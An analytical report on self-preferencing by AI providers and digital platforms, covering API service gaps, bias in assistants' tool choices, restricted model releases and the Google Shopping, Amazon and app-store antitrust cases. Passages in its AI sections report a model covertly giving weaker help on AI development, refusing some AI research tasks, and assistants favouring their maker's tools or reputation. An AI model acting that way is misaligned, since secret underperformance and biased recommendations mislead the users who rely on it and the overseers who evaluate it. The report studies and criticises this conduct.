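Besanson adds a second period to the model to show why a provider might offer rivals equal service at first. A rival builds its product around the API while service is equal, which makes switching to another provider expensive. The provider can then worsen the service until the rival is almost ready to switch. Something similar happened to assistants on WhatsApp, though Meta banned them without worsening their service first.

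Developers had a similar suspicion in early 2026, when Claude Opus 4.6 seemed to get worse before Anthropic released its successor. Some thought Anthropic had moved computing power to newer models, which Anthropic denied. Besanson treats the suspicion as a hypothesis to test, because a shortage of computing power or a change in what people were asking could have looked the same to outsiders.

### Checking the model against its own figures

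Besanson estimates a service gap of 0.27 for Google, the largest of any provider, and 0.20 for OpenAI. His formula does not produce these numbers from the inputs he gives. For Google he uses *α* = 0.8, *m* = 0.4, *γ* = 1 and 20 rivals. If those rivals shared every customer Google did not have, and Google lost no API revenue at all, the gap would be

0.8 × 0.4 × 1.05 × *S* × (1 − *S*).

Since *S* × (1 − *S*) is never more than 0.25, the gap can't exceed 0.084, less than a third of the reported figure. Even with a single rival, it couldn't exceed 0.16. Under the formula, Google has no reason to discriminate at his standard API price of 0.15.

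The ranking is no more reliable than the sizes of the gaps. The product of OpenAI's inputs, *α* = 0.75 and *m* = 0.5, is larger than Google's, so the formula would give OpenAI the wider gap if market shares and API terms were equal. Besanson says the ranking depends mainly on profit margins and on how many products each company owns, but the formula does not include the number of products. He calls the figures a comparative mapping rather than estimates, but they should still follow from the model.

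The directions of the results are much more reliable. A provider has more reason to discriminate when its own agent earns a high margin and the model matters a lot to an agent's quality. It has less reason when it earns a lot from the API or its customers can easily leave. These results come from a trade-off that would exist in most economic models of the market. They also fit Anthropic's record reasonably well. Anthropic gets about 80% of its revenue from businesses and the API, and Besanson found no public evidence that it gives Claude Code better service than paying API customers. It restricted outside harnesses as a group only on flat-rate subscriptions, where their extra use earned it nothing. This doesn't prove that Anthropic meant to favor its own agent, because the cost of that extra use would also explain the restriction.

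Besanson suggests auditing the gap by sending identical requests through a provider's own product and its API at the same time of day, for several months, and comparing speed, errors and limits. As of April 2026, he wrote, nobody had systematically measured such gaps in public data. A difference would still need interpreting, because the product may add instructions or reuse stored answers in ways the API does not.

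### Which agent an assistant calls

An assistant that can't do a job alone may call another agent or a tool. Someone who asks ChatGPT for a hotel might get an answer from Booking.com's app, a competitor's app or OpenAI's own web search. The software usually makes that choice by giving the model a short description of each available tool and letting it pick. Choosing a tool is a form of ranking, although the user may never see a list.

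A small preference can decide many of these choices. Suppose a rival's tool is better, and an unbiased assistant would call it twice as often as its maker's own. If the assistant instead gives its maker's tool three times its proper weight, it will call that tool three times for every two calls to the rival's. The maker's share of requests rises from 33% to 60% although neither tool has changed, and the rival still gets enough requests to make the result look like competition.

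Besanson's model predicts more bias when the provider's own tool is profitable, when users pay little attention, and when outsiders cannot easily observe the choice. Kapoor, Kolt and Lazar (2025), in *Build Agent Advocates, Not Platform Agents*, expect users to pay less attention over time. A person comparing hotels online can check a second site, but no longer does so after handing the whole trip to an agent. The agent can then favour its owner's products, or those of sellers who buy advertisements or share revenue with it. They propose an agent that runs on the user's device or in a private cloud and acts only for the user. Such an agent would still need a capable model, so they also call for public access to models that no platform owns.

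Hetzscholdt's *AI providers have already used their control over access* (2026), a post credited to ChatGPT-6, reports that researchers auditing models from several companies found that the models describe their own maker's controversies more kindly than similar ones at other firms. Kinder descriptions could influence a user who asks which coding agent to buy. The results so far are suggestive, but they don't establish that a model calls its maker's tools more often, since a company may use quite different methods to train a model's tool choices and its opinions.

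It is hard to tell from counts alone whether a model's choice of tools is biased. If Gemini sends 60% of music requests to YouTube Music, the reason may be bias, or it may be that YouTube Music has more of the songs people ask for. Besanson lists the need for an independent measure of quality as the main obstacle. A tester can avoid that need by giving the model two tools that do the same thing and have identical descriptions but different company names. If the tester alternates their order, an unbiased model should choose each about half the time. If it picks its maker's tool in 700 of 1,000 trials, the company name is the most likely explanation.

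That test would miss any bias in the directory from which the assistant draws its tools. The host can leave a rival out of the directory, approve it months late, or file it under a category that the assistant rarely searches. The assistant's choices would then favour the host even if the model chose fairly among the available tools. An auditor would need the list of tools submitted to the directory as well as the list of those accepted.

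### Restricted release of the strongest models

Until 2026 a provider's best model was usually available to any paying customer. In April 2026 Anthropic limited Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations because it was unusually good at finding software flaws, an ability useful to attackers as well as defenders. The programme, Project Glasswing, had roughly 50 partners at first and 150 by June, according to Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* (2026).

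On 9 June Anthropic released the next version in two forms, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share the same underlying model (Anthropic, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, 2026). Fable 5, open to everyone, passes some requests about subjects such as cybersecurity to a weaker model and notifies the user. Mythos 5 lifts some of those safeguards for approved organisations. By November, organisations working in cybersecurity or biomedical research could apply for Mythos through verification programmes.

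Besanson treats restricted release as a separate way to foreclose rivals. A provider gains more from it when the restricted model is much better than the public one and when more customers lack access to it. The advantage lasts longer than a difference in speed, because it ends only when the provider releases the model or somebody else builds one as good. A start-up selling a security agent can't make up the difference by writing a better harness if its largest competitor has access to Mythos.

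The same restriction can protect the public. Let *E* be the expected damage if everyone had the model, *G* the fraction of it that the restriction prevents, and *L* the harm from weaker competition. The restriction does more good than harm when

*E* × *G* > *L*.

Suppose open release would cause $10 billion of damage and a restriction would prevent 60% of it. The restriction is worthwhile if the weaker competition it causes costs less than $6 billion, whether or not the provider profits. The provider's profit therefore doesn't show that its safety reason is false.

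The choice of partners is better evidence of motive. Glasswing included Google and Microsoft, both direct competitors, which is hard to reconcile with a plan to keep Mythos from rivals. This is less reassuring for small companies. Forrester thought the programme had widened the gap between organisations that could get and afford such a model and those that could not.

Restrictions can also come from outside the company. Martin (2026) reports in *Anthropic cuts top-tier AI access after US foreigner ban* that Anthropic cut access to both models on 12 June, after the US government ordered it to block foreign nationals. A rival agent abroad that depended on Fable 5 would have lost access to it three days after launch because of the government's order, not a commercial decision by Anthropic.

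### Limits on building competing models

A safety rule is hardest to distinguish from a competitive advantage when it applies to a provider's competitors. Anthropic disclosed in its 319-page safety document for Claude Fable 5 that the model would deliberately give weaker help with advanced AI development, such as building the systems that train large models. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, reports that Anthropic openly redirected requests about cybersecurity and biology but hid this limit from users. Anthropic said the limit avoided speeding up "the actors most willing to violate" its terms, and estimated that it affected about 0.03% of traffic.

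That is 300 requests in a million, but share of traffic is a poor measure of the effect on competition, because few people build large models and those who do are the most likely to become Anthropic's rivals. Jeremy Howard, who heads the research group Fast AI, objected that Anthropic allowed itself to use its best model for this research while hindering others. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, thought the policy strengthened the argument that "AI safety has been hype to justify monopolistic behavior by labs".

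Anthropic's safety case is coherent, since a company that believes AI development is moving dangerously fast has a reason not to speed up its competitors. Howard's objection still points to a gap in it, because the same belief is a reason for Anthropic to slow its own research, which limiting customers does not do. Anthropic might answer that it trusts its own precautions more than other people's, and it may be right, but every competitor could make the same claim.

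Hiding the limit made it worse for customers, whatever the motive. A developer who knows about the limit can use another model, but one who unknowingly receives a weakened answer may spend a week on bad code and then blame their own design. In Besanson's terms, secrecy keeps customers from leaving over poor service, which removes the main restraint on providing it. Anthropic apologised within about a day of the launch and said it would make the limit visible.

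According to Hetzscholdt's post, Anthropic still deliberately held back improvement in some skills when it released Fable 5.2 in November. These were the skills that most directly speed up frontier AI development, such as designing new model architectures. Anthropic disclosed the limit and said that ordinary machine-learning research was unaffected. The independent evaluator METR found that the model frequently refused a handful of AI research tasks. It found no meaningful sign that the model was secretly underperforming, but said its methods could miss subtle cases. ChatGPT-6's account of Anthropic deserves some caution because ChatGPT-6 is made by Anthropic's main competitor, though the finding reported here favours Anthropic.

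### What providers see of their customers' traffic

A coding agent's requests to a model provider may include the customer's source code, the harness's private instructions and a description of each tool. A competitor that read thousands of these requests would learn how the agent works, which jobs people give it and where it fails. Even a provider that never reads them has to count tokens for billing, so it knows which customers are growing. Regulators have had a similar worry about Amazon and the sellers on its marketplace.

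Many businesses had zero data retention contracts, under which the provider kept none of this text. Anthropic ended this arrangement for its strongest models in June 2026, and Forrester notes that the change overrode existing contracts. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* (2026) requires it to keep prompts and outputs for 30 days on every platform that offers these models, including other companies' clouds. The safety reason is that a request may look harmless on its own but be part of an attack, and Anthropic can't see the whole series if it deletes each request immediately.

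Anthropic promised not to train new models on the retained text, to use it only for safety, and to log each time an employee viewed it. If Anthropic keeps those promises, the Claude Code team learns nothing from Cursor's prompts. Customers have to take much of this on trust, because the people who could break the rule and those who check the log work for the same company.

Microsoft, which resells Claude and competes with it, did not want to rely on that promise immediately. It restricted its employees' use of Fable 5 while its lawyers reviewed the terms, according to TechRadar's *Microsoft limits employee use of Claude Fable 5 over data retention concerns*. Few agent developers could do the same without losing a model their customers expect.

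Competition between providers then improved the terms. CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* reports that OpenAI announced a way to monitor its strongest models for misuse without keeping customers' text, and that Anthropic dropped its own retention requirement about a month later. Anthropic's technical documentation, *API and data retention*, still requires 30 days' retention for Fable 5.2 "unless expressly authorized by Anthropic". Both can be true if Anthropic now grants exemptions to customers that ask. A large bank can probably get one, but a start-up whose product competes with Claude Code needs the exemption more and has less power to demand it.

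Partnerships between cloud companies and AI developers have also given the cloud companies sensitive technical and business information that others could not get, according to a US Federal Trade Commission finding summarised in Hetzscholdt's post. An agent developer can therefore have two suppliers that compete with it, one providing the model and the other the servers it runs on.

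## Ranking and seller data at Google and Amazon

Most disputes over AI agents are too recent to show what happens to rivals. Google's comparison shopping service and Amazon's marketplace have longer records, which include traffic figures, court rulings and attempted remedies. The Google case is about ranking, while the Amazon cases are about both ranking and information, because Amazon sells goods in a store where it can see how other companies' products sell.

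### How Google demoted comparison sites

A comparison shopping site shows what several shops charge for a product, such as a coffee machine. It needs visitors to earn money and to attract shops, and many of its visitors come from Google. Google launched its own comparison shopping service, Froogle, in Europe in 2004. Froogle did badly, and the European Commission's *Antitrust* (2017) quotes an internal Google document from 2006: "Froogle simply doesn't work".

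In 2008 Google began changing how its search engine treated comparison sites, starting in Germany and the United Kingdom. It put results from its own service in a box with pictures at or near the top of the page. Rival sites could appear only as ordinary links, in an order set by Google's general ranking algorithms. Those algorithms included criteria that pushed comparison sites down, and Google did not apply them to its own service. Even the highest-ranked rival appeared, on average, on the fourth page of results.

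Few people click past the first page of search results. On a desktop computer, the top ordinary result gets about 35% of all clicks on ordinary results, and the ten results on the first page together get about 95%. The first result on page two gets about 1%. To separate the effect of position from that of relevance, the Commission also considered what happens when the same link moves. Moving the top result to third place cut its clicks by about half, even though its relevance hadn't changed.

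From the start of the practice in each country to the Commission's decision, traffic to Google's service grew 45-fold in the United Kingdom, 35-fold in Germany and 14-fold in Italy. That growth is weak evidence by itself, because the service started small and online shopping was growing anyway. The rivals' losses are better evidence because they were sudden. After Google's demotions, traffic to certain sites fell by 85% in the United Kingdom, 80% in France and up to 92% in Germany, and the Commission found that other factors could not explain the drops. Some sites partly recovered, but none fully. These percentages describe particular websites, so they do not measure the average loss.

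In June 2017 the Commission fined Google €2.42 billion for abusing its dominance in search. It gave Google 90 days to start positioning and displaying rival services by the same methods as its own, and left Google to decide how to comply.

### What the EU courts decided

Google challenged the decision and lost in the General Court in 2021 and the Court of Justice in 2024. The General Court of the European Union explained in *The General Court largely dismisses Google's action* (2021) that the practice could weaken competition because comparison sites depended heavily on Google's traffic, users focused on the first few results, and the sites could not adequately replace lost visitors through advertising, mobile apps or other means. The court also thought it abnormal for a general search engine, whose value lies in being open to everyone's content, to promote only its own specialised results.

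Google argued that its changes had made search better. The court accepted that the ranking criteria and the box might each be an improvement, but not that this justified treating rivals differently. A rival's result could never appear in the box on the same terms as Google's, however relevant it was. The court did not have to decide which service was better, because Google treated results differently depending on who owned them.

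This helps avoid the disagreements about merit that complicate most self-preferencing cases. An authority can find out whether a rival's AI travel agent could ever have ranked first, even if it cannot tell whether that agent is better than the platform's.

The General Court annulled the Commission's finding of harm in the market for general search, for lack of proof. The Court of Justice of the European Union said in *The Court of Justice upholds the fine of €2.4 billion* (2024) that a dominant company does not break the law merely by treating its own products better. Whether such treatment is illegal depends on the market and the circumstances, and the court found Google's conduct discriminatory in this case.

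Other parts of the judgment help complainants. Clifford Chance (2024), a law firm, explains that the strict *Bronner* conditions for refusals of access did not apply, because the rival sites already appeared in Google's results and objected to how Google treated them there. The Commission also does not always have to reconstruct what would have happened without the conduct. An AI company relying on the judgment would still need to show it depended on the host's traffic. That would be easier for a booking agent that people reach through a phone's assistant than for ChatGPT, which most users open directly.

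### Why the American case closed

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) investigated similar complaints and closed that part of its inquiry in January 2013 without taking action. The *Statement of the Federal Trade Commission Regarding Google's Search Practices* (2013) nonetheless reports that Google demoted rival comparison sites, moving all but one or two off the first page of shopping results, and that those sites lost significant traffic.

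The FTC concluded that Google had made the changes mainly to improve its product rather than to exclude competitors. Google had tested its boxes and moved its own content down when a high position made the results worse for users. Click data suggested that people benefited, and competing search engines had adopted similar designs. Demoting comparison sites had also made room for shops' own websites, which gave users more variety. The FTC did not want to second-guess a product design when the company had a plausible justification and ample evidence for it.

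The argument about variety is a good reason to demote comparison sites, since a page of ten such sites leaves the user with ten more searches to do, but it doesn't justify exempting Google's own comparison service. The FTC weighed the changes by their overall effect on users, while the EU courts concentrated on the exemption. The American approach protects improvements that happen to hurt competitors, but it lets a company defend unequal treatment by citing a benefit that equal treatment would also have produced.

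In 2015, the Wall Street Journal accidentally received part of an internal FTC report on Google. According to *Remedies for Self-Preferencing* (Hyman, Rahmati and Franklyn, 2026), the report described "a strategy of demoting or refusing to display links to certain vertical websites", meaning specialised search sites. Documents published by Politico in 2021 suggested that the FTC's lawyers had been keen to bring a case but its economists had not.

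### Bidding for a place in the box

Google responded to the 2017 decision by auctioning places in the box at the top of the page. Rival comparison services could bid from 28 September that year. According to the Knight Georgetown Institute, a research centre, Google also separated its shopping business from the rest of the company, and that business had to bid too.

A shop that wants a coffee machine advertised in the box gives its product details to a comparison service, which bids on its behalf. If a user clicks on the advertisement, the comparison service pays Google and can charge the shop. But the click normally takes the user straight to the shop. The comparison service may earn a small margin, but these users don't visit its website, compare prices there or learn to return to it.

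An auction can also transfer most of that margin to Google. Suppose a shop pays a comparison service 60 cents for a click, and two services have costs of 5 and 7 cents per click. The first can bid up to 55 cents without losing money, and the second up to 53. If the first wins by just outbidding the second, it keeps about 2 cents and Google receives about 53. When Google's own shopping business wins at that price, the 53 cents stay within the company, even though every bidder faces the same rules. An equal message fee on WhatsApp would likewise have cost Meta nothing overall.

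Google could reasonably reply that it has always auctioned advertising space and that the Commission did not tell it to give space away. Shops did get more clicks, but the Commission's complaint had been about comparison services, and Margrethe Vestager, then its competition chief, was dissatisfied with their results. Truth on the Market's *Case closed* (2021) quotes her as saying that "we still do not see much traffic for viable competitors".

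*Google's (Non-) Compliance with the EU Shopping Decision* (Hoppner, 2020) is the most detailed criticism and uses data from 25 comparison services in 21 countries. Their traffic from Google's ordinary search results had not increased, although online shopping had grown. The few links in the box that led to a comparison site accounted for less than 1% of traffic. Clicks through to shops had risen, but so had the cost of winning them, and the services made little profit from bidding. Hoppner is a partner at the law firm Hausfeld, and the services that supplied the data had an interest in showing that the remedy had failed. Two of them, PriceRunner and Idealo, have sued Google for damages.

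The remedy looked more effective when measured by the number of companies in Google's shopping box than by the number of visitors they received. MediaPost reports a study in which companies other than Google placed 47% of the shopping ads on Google in the United Kingdom. Rival comparison sites placed only 19%, and marketing agencies that had joined the auction placed most of the other non-Google ads. Google's own share had fallen from about 68% in 2018 to 51% in 2019, but bringing more bidders into the auction was not the remedy's aim.

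Hyman and colleagues tested how changes to Google's search pages affect clicks. They compared pages in three European countries with pages in the United States, where neither the 2017 remedy nor the DMA applied, and then showed people simulated versions. The remedy and the DMA had both changed the layout and labels, and these changes led people to click more often on rivals' links. The effect was modest and depended partly on how well known the rival was. They also found that other changes to the page could erase the small benefit of remedies Google had offered before 2017. FairSearch, a group of Google's competitors, paid for part of the research. A simulation can't show whether people would change their habits over several years.

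Google maintains that it complied, and in June 2026 it told a tribunal that its changes had ended the anticompetitive practices (Janes, *Google Says Shopping Search Remedy Ended Antitrust Abuse*, 2026). A week later, Sweden's Patent and Market Court disagreed and awarded PriceRunner about 14.3 billion kronor (roughly €1.3 billion) before interest for lost business in Sweden, Denmark and the United Kingdom (*Google is to pay damages to PriceRunner*, 2026).

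Wolters Kluwer's *Did Google's 2017 'fix' Actually Fix Anything?* gives the court's reasons. The court regarded the box as still Google's own comparison service, because people used it as one, and regarded the companies that bought places in it as advertising agents for shops. Google confirmed that it had not materially changed the algorithms that demoted rivals' ordinary links. Visits to rivals from those links stayed low while traffic through the box kept growing. Google chose not to supply its own traffic figures. The Commission told the court that it had never taken a position on whether Google complied, so Google could not use the Commission's silence as a defence.

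The judgment is better evidence that the auction failed than of how much money the failure cost. The court rejected both sides' accounts of how the market would have developed without the abuse and made its own estimate, about a quarter of what PriceRunner had claimed. Wolters Kluwer expects Google to appeal. In November 2025, a German court had ordered Google to pay Idealo €465 million, according to The Paypers. Both awards came more than eight years after the Commission's decision, too late for the companies to use the money to keep up with Google.

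### The Digital Markets Act decision

The Commission did not pursue Google further over the auction and turned to Article 6(5) of the DMA, which forbids gatekeepers from ranking their own services more favourably than similar services from other companies. That rule has applied to Google Search since March 2024. On 23 July 2026 the Commission fined Google €460 million for breaching it, and another €430 million for restricting how app developers on Google Play could tell customers about cheaper offers elsewhere (European Commission, *Commission fines Google €890 million for breaches of the Digital Markets Act*, 2026).

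The search decision covers nine Google services. Six help people buy or book something or find a place, and include the units for products, flights, trains and hotels. The other three are translation, sports results and games, which include a version of solitaire that Google built. According to PPC Land, the Commission asked whether each service was distinct from Google's search engine, whether other companies offered something similar, and whether Google gave its own version more prominence. The Commission did not have to show that anyone was harmed. It also did not have to define a market, because a service can be "similar" if it performs the same tasks, even if users would not readily switch to it.

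Dropping those requirements made the case faster. The Commission took about 28 months from the date the duty applied, compared with almost seven years from opening its investigation to the 2017 decision. The drawback is that the Commission can prohibit a feature without knowing whether the feature hurt competitors or helped users.

The decision also rules out the approach Google took in 2017. The Commission held that Google does not treat a company equally if that company must, without justification, become Google's business partner to be equally prominent, because it then supplies Google's service instead of competing with it. Google can comply by giving similar services the same prominence as its own, or by no longer giving its own extra prominence. It had 60 days to comply, until about 21 September.

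Google's head of global affairs, Kent Walker, argued that compliance would mean removing useful features, according to PPC Land (2026). The decision offers an alternative to removing them, but his objection is partly valid. A results page has room for only a few large boxes, so Google can't give one to every hotel site and would have to choose among them. If Google removed its own box instead, some users would lose a quick way to compare prices, and rivals would gain only some of the clicks.

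The companies that want more visibility also compete with one another, because a place that Google gives to a booking site is one that an airline or hotel can't have. In a *Joint Industry Statement* (2026) published by CER, rail, airline and hospitality groups welcomed the decision but said the practical details of compliance were still unresolved.

The fine is unlikely to change much because it is about 0.13% of Alphabet's annual turnover, or less than half a day's worth. If Google does not comply, the Commission can issue a further decision imposing penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover for each day of delay. At Alphabet's 2025 turnover, that is about €49 million a day, so ten days of penalties could exceed the original fine. The Commission said in July that Google's tests of new layouts for shopping, hotels and flights were substantial progress.

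The decision does not cover AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries above Google's search results, or AI Mode, which answers searches in a conversation. The Commission is still discussing Google's proposals for applying the decision's principles to them. The Initiative for Neutral Search, quoted by Tech Policy Press, wants the ban on self-preferencing to cover both. PPC Land points out that the Commission treated the sports unit as a separate service partly because Google fills it with licensed data instead of searching the whole web. That reasoning would be easier to apply to an AI answer built from licensed sources than to one that summarises ordinary web pages.

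### Amazon's default offer

Several companies can sell the same coffee machine on Amazon, but they share one product page. Amazon chooses one offer as the default and shows it in a panel known as the Buy Box. That seller gets the sale when a customer presses the buy button. The other offers are behind a link. The FTC says in its complaint against Amazon that nearly 98% of purchases go through the Buy Box.

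Amazon selects the default offer using price, delivery and the seller's record, among other things, but does not publish the formula. The weight given to each factor can decide which offer wins. Suppose Amazon adds €1.50 to each offer's price for every day of delivery and picks the lowest total. Its own offer of €22 with next-day delivery scores €23.50 and beats a rival's offer of €20 with three-day delivery, which scores €24.50. If each day added only €0.50, the rival would win by €21.50 to €22.50. Either figure might reflect what shoppers want, and an outsider who saw only the winning offers would have trouble telling whether Amazon had chosen the figure to favor itself.

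Amazon can also favour its own services without favouring its own goods. Other sellers can pay to use its warehouses and delivery business, and Italy's competition authority fined it €1.1 billion in 2021 for favouring those who did. When Amazon does this, a seller who stores goods elsewhere may have to move them to Amazon's warehouses to become more visible, even if another company delivers just as fast.

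### Do Amazon's own brands rank higher?

Amazon also sells products under its own brands, such as Amazon Basics. In *Self-Preferencing at Amazon* (2023), Chiara Farronato, Andrey Fradkin and Alexander MacKay studied where these brands appeared in search results. They recruited people to install a browser extension that recorded their searches and the products Amazon showed them, in order. The data therefore came from real shoppers' searches rather than artificial ones.

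Among products with similar observable characteristics, such as price and customer ratings, Amazon's brands ranked higher than other companies' products. This advantage was 30% to 60% as large as the one Amazon gives to sponsored products, whose sellers pay for position.

Farronato, Fradkin and MacKay could not rule out that Amazon's brands were better in ways they did not observe. Amazon knows how often customers return a product and how often they buy it after seeing it, and could use that information to rank everyone's goods fairly. Shoppers may also trust a familiar brand. The study is therefore stronger evidence that Amazon's brands are ranked differently than it is of the reason.

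Another check is to compare how products sell in the same position for the same search. Suppose that in fifth place, 4 in 100 people buy a typical outside product but only 3 in 100 buy an Amazon brand. Amazon would then seem to be ranking its own products higher than shoppers' choices justify. Equal sales would be less conclusive, since people might buy the Amazon brand only because they recognise the name.

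### What Amazon learns from its sellers

When a seller tries out a new product on Amazon's marketplace, Amazon can tell whether people want it from the orders, revenue, page visits and complaints. Amazon told critics that its rules barred employees from using an individual seller's data to develop Amazon's own products. In April 2020 the Wall Street Journal reported that employees had done so, in one case by studying sales of a car-boot organiser from a small Brooklyn company, Fortem, before Amazon launched similar ones. Amazon said that such conduct would break its rules and that it would investigate.

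In *Competing with Complementors* (2018), Feng Zhu and Qihong Liu recorded about 164,000 products in 22 subcategories that only outside sellers offered on Amazon in June 2013. Ten months later, Amazon had begun selling about 3% of them itself. These were the same products, not Amazon-branded copies. Amazon was more likely to start selling products that were popular and had good reviews, and less likely to start selling those that required a lot of effort from sellers to build up sales.

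Amazon's entry increased demand for the products and lowered shipping costs, so customers gained something. Affected sellers became less inclined to expand on the platform. But neither result proves that Amazon misused private data. Any sensible retailer would prefer popular products, and Zhu and Liu worked from public sales ranks and reviews. Sellers may also have held back because they faced a cheaper competitor, regardless of how Amazon had chosen the product.

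The possible long-term harm is that sellers stop experimenting. Let *c* be the cost of trying a product, *p* the chance that it succeeds and *V* the profit from a success. If Amazon enters a fraction *e* of successful products and takes a share *t* of the seller's profit on each, trying a new product pays only when

*p* × *V* × (1 − *e* × *t*) > *c*.

Suppose a trial costs €2,000 and has a 5% chance of earning €50,000. Its expected return is €2,500, so it is worth making. If Amazon enters 60% of the successes and takes half the profit, the expected return falls to €1,750 and the seller is better off not trying. An entry rate of 3% across all products understates the effect on sellers, because Amazon's entry was concentrated among the few successes they depend on to pay for their failures.

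Private data makes this problem worse by letting Amazon act sooner and avoid products that fail. A developer faces the same problem if its model supplier can see which of its agent's functions people use. Amazon may also have gained an advantage from combined sales figures, which are anonymous only when several companies contribute to them. If one seller accounts for 99% of sales in a category, the category total shows almost exactly how much that seller sold.

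### The European commitments of 2022

In 2019 the European Commission opened an investigation into Amazon's use of seller data. In November 2020 it gave its preliminary view that large amounts of private seller data were reaching employees of Amazon's retail business and its automated systems. It also opened a second case, about the Buy Box and Prime, Amazon's subscription for fast delivery. Both cases ended in December 2022, when Amazon made legally binding promises. The Commission imposed no fine and did not rule on whether Amazon had broken the law.

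Amazon promised not to use independent sellers' private data in its competing retail business, which includes both goods it resells and its own brands. The promise covers automated tools as well as employees. It puts an information barrier between the two businesses but lets Amazon keep both, so it is much less restrictive than a ban on companies selling in their own marketplaces.

Amazon also promised to treat all sellers equally when choosing the default offer, and to show a second offer when one differed enough in price or delivery. It agreed to set fair conditions for Prime and to let Prime sellers choose their own delivery companies. The promises about Prime and the second offer last seven years, and the others last five. An independent trustee monitors whether Amazon keeps its promises, and the Commission can fine it up to 10% of its annual turnover for breaking them.

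There is little public evidence of what the promises have achieved. The second offer is easy to see on the page, but it helps rivals only if shoppers choose it. The Commission evidently foresaw this, since Amazon had to agree to review the presentation if the offer attracted too little attention. That makes the promise more useful than Google's auction, which opened the box to rivals without checking whether people reached their sites. The promise about data is harder for outsiders to assess, because a manager can't forget a seller's figures after seeing them, and a decision to stock a popular product looks much the same whether it was based on private figures or public reviews.

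The effect has been harder to measure since March 2024, when Amazon's marketplace came under the DMA, which also bans platforms from using business customers' private data to compete with those customers. If sellers are doing better, researchers will find it hard to tell which set of rules caused the improvement.

### The American case against Amazon

The FTC and 17 states sued Amazon in federal court in Washington state in September 2023, alleging that it illegally maintains monopolies over online superstores (shops that sell a wide range of goods) and over the services that sellers buy from it. Self-preferencing is only part of the case. The FTC says Amazon biases its search results towards its own products "over ones that Amazon knows are of better quality" (quoted by Hyman and colleagues).

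More of the complaint concerns Amazon's treatment of sellers. According to the FTC, Amazon punishes sellers who offer lower prices on other websites, for example by denying them the Buy Box. Sellers then have little reason to offer discounts elsewhere, which makes it harder for other stores to attract customers with lower prices. The FTC also says Amazon in effect requires sellers to use its warehouses if they want their goods to qualify for Prime, and it objects to high fees and to advertisements that crowd out more relevant results.

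Amazon replies that it should not have to promote an offer that customers can find for less elsewhere, and that its methods keep prices low and deliveries fast. This is a reasonable defence of not recommending one expensive offer. It is less convincing if sellers usually respond by raising their prices on other websites, because then nobody gets the lower price. The court will have to decide which effect is larger.

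This broader case suits American law better than a complaint about ranking alone, because US courts seldom require a company to treat its rivals as well as it treats itself. Evidence that Amazon knowingly showed customers worse products could still help the FTC by undermining the claim that the rankings serve shoppers. In 2024 Judge John Chun dismissed some of the states' claims but let most of the case proceed. He later scheduled the trial for February 2027.

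## Access, fees and review in Apple's and Google's app stores

In most countries, Apple's App Store is the only ordinary way to install an iPhone app. Google's Android allows other stores, but most of its users get their apps from Google Play. Both companies also offer their own apps, such as Apple Music and Google Photos, and control the terms on which competing apps reach users. They charge a commission on digital sales, which is no real cost to their own apps. They write the rules for admission and employ the people who review each app. They have also limited what developers may tell users about cheaper offers elsewhere, a practice known as anti-steering.

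### A €10 subscription

Apple's standard commission on a subscription sold inside an iPhone app is 30% in the first year and 15% after that. Suppose Spotify and Apple Music each charge €10 a month and pay €6.50 of it to the owners of the music. For a subscription sold in its iPhone app, Spotify also pays Apple €3 a month in the first year and keeps €0.50. From the second year, it pays Apple €1.50 and keeps €2. Apple keeps €3.50 a month from an Apple Music subscriber in both periods.

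Spotify would have to charge €14.29 to keep €3.50 in the first year. In the mid-2010s it charged €12.99 on the iPhone for a subscription that cost €9.99 on its website. Apple's rules stopped Spotify from mentioning the lower price in the app, so a user who didn't know about the website saw only that Apple Music was cheaper.

The commission also affects how much Apple gains by weakening Spotify. When a first-year subscriber who pays for Spotify in the app switches to Apple Music, Apple earns €3.50 instead of the €3 commission, a gain of 50 cents. Apple earns nothing from a subscriber who pays on Spotify's website, so it gains the full €3.50 if that person switches. Spotify stopped selling new subscriptions in its iPhone app in 2016, which gave Apple more reason to favour its own service.

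### The European music-streaming decision

After a complaint from Spotify, the European Commission fined Apple more than €1.8 billion in March 2024. It found that Apple had abused its dominant position by stopping music-streaming apps from telling iPhone users about cheaper subscriptions elsewhere. The Commission considered the restrictions neither necessary nor proportionate, and thought many users had paid more because of them. The Commission had earlier dropped its objection to Apple's compulsory payment system, so the decision did not outlaw Apple's fee on in-app payments. Apple appealed the decision.

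The Digital Markets Act also requires gatekeepers to let developers steer users to outside offers. The Commission fined Apple €500 million in April 2025 for restricting this, and one of its July 2026 fines on Google was for similar restrictions on Google Play.

### How Apple answered an American court order

Epic Games, which makes the game Fortnite, sued Apple in 2020. After a trial, Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers rejected Epic's antitrust claims and let Apple keep requiring its own payment system for purchases inside apps. But she found Apple's limits on steering users to outside payment unfair under California law, and ordered it to stop prohibiting buttons, links and "other calls to action" that did this. The order took effect in January 2024.

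Apple then allowed links but charged a commission of 12% to 27% on purchases made through them, according to IPWatchdog's *High Court Grants Cert in Apple's Challenge to Ninth Circuit Contempt Ruling* (2026). According to the rulings collected in Apple's *Appendix to Application Directed to the Honorable Elena Kagan to Stay Mandate* (2026), managers had compared two options. Commission-free links with tight limits on their design and placement might have cost Apple hundreds of millions of dollars in revenue, or even billions. A 27% commission with few limits would have cost tens of millions. Apple chose to impose both the commission and the tight limits.

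The 27% rate was three percentage points below the standard commission, but the dating app Bumble had told Apple that processing payments cost developers more than that. Developers also lose some buyers on the way to an outside website, which Apple's staff called "breakage". Let *b* be the share of buyers lost, *f* Apple's fee on a linked purchase and *k* the cost of taking payment. If the price is the same in both places, a link earns a developer more than a sale at the 30% commission only when

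(1 − *b*) × (1 − *f* − *k*) > 0.70.

If *k* is 3.5% and *f* is 27%, the left side is below 0.70 even if every buyer completes the purchase. If *f* were zero, the developer could lose up to 27% of buyers and still earn more. Apple's analysts made a similar calculation to find how much breakage would make links unprofitable.

Apple's design rules increased the number of customers lost between the app and the developer's website. Developers could not put a link on the page where users chose what to buy, and had to word it using one of five set phrases. The link could not log users in to the developer's website. Each time a user followed a link, Apple showed a full-screen warning that it was not responsible for the privacy or security of purchases on the web. A member of the team that wrote the warning had recommended the phrase "external website" because it sounded "scary, so execs will love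 it".

Large video and news services had another reason not to use links, since they would lose a special 15% rate on sales inside their apps. By May 2024, only 34 of about 136,000 developers had applied to use links, and 17 of those had not been selling anything inside their apps.

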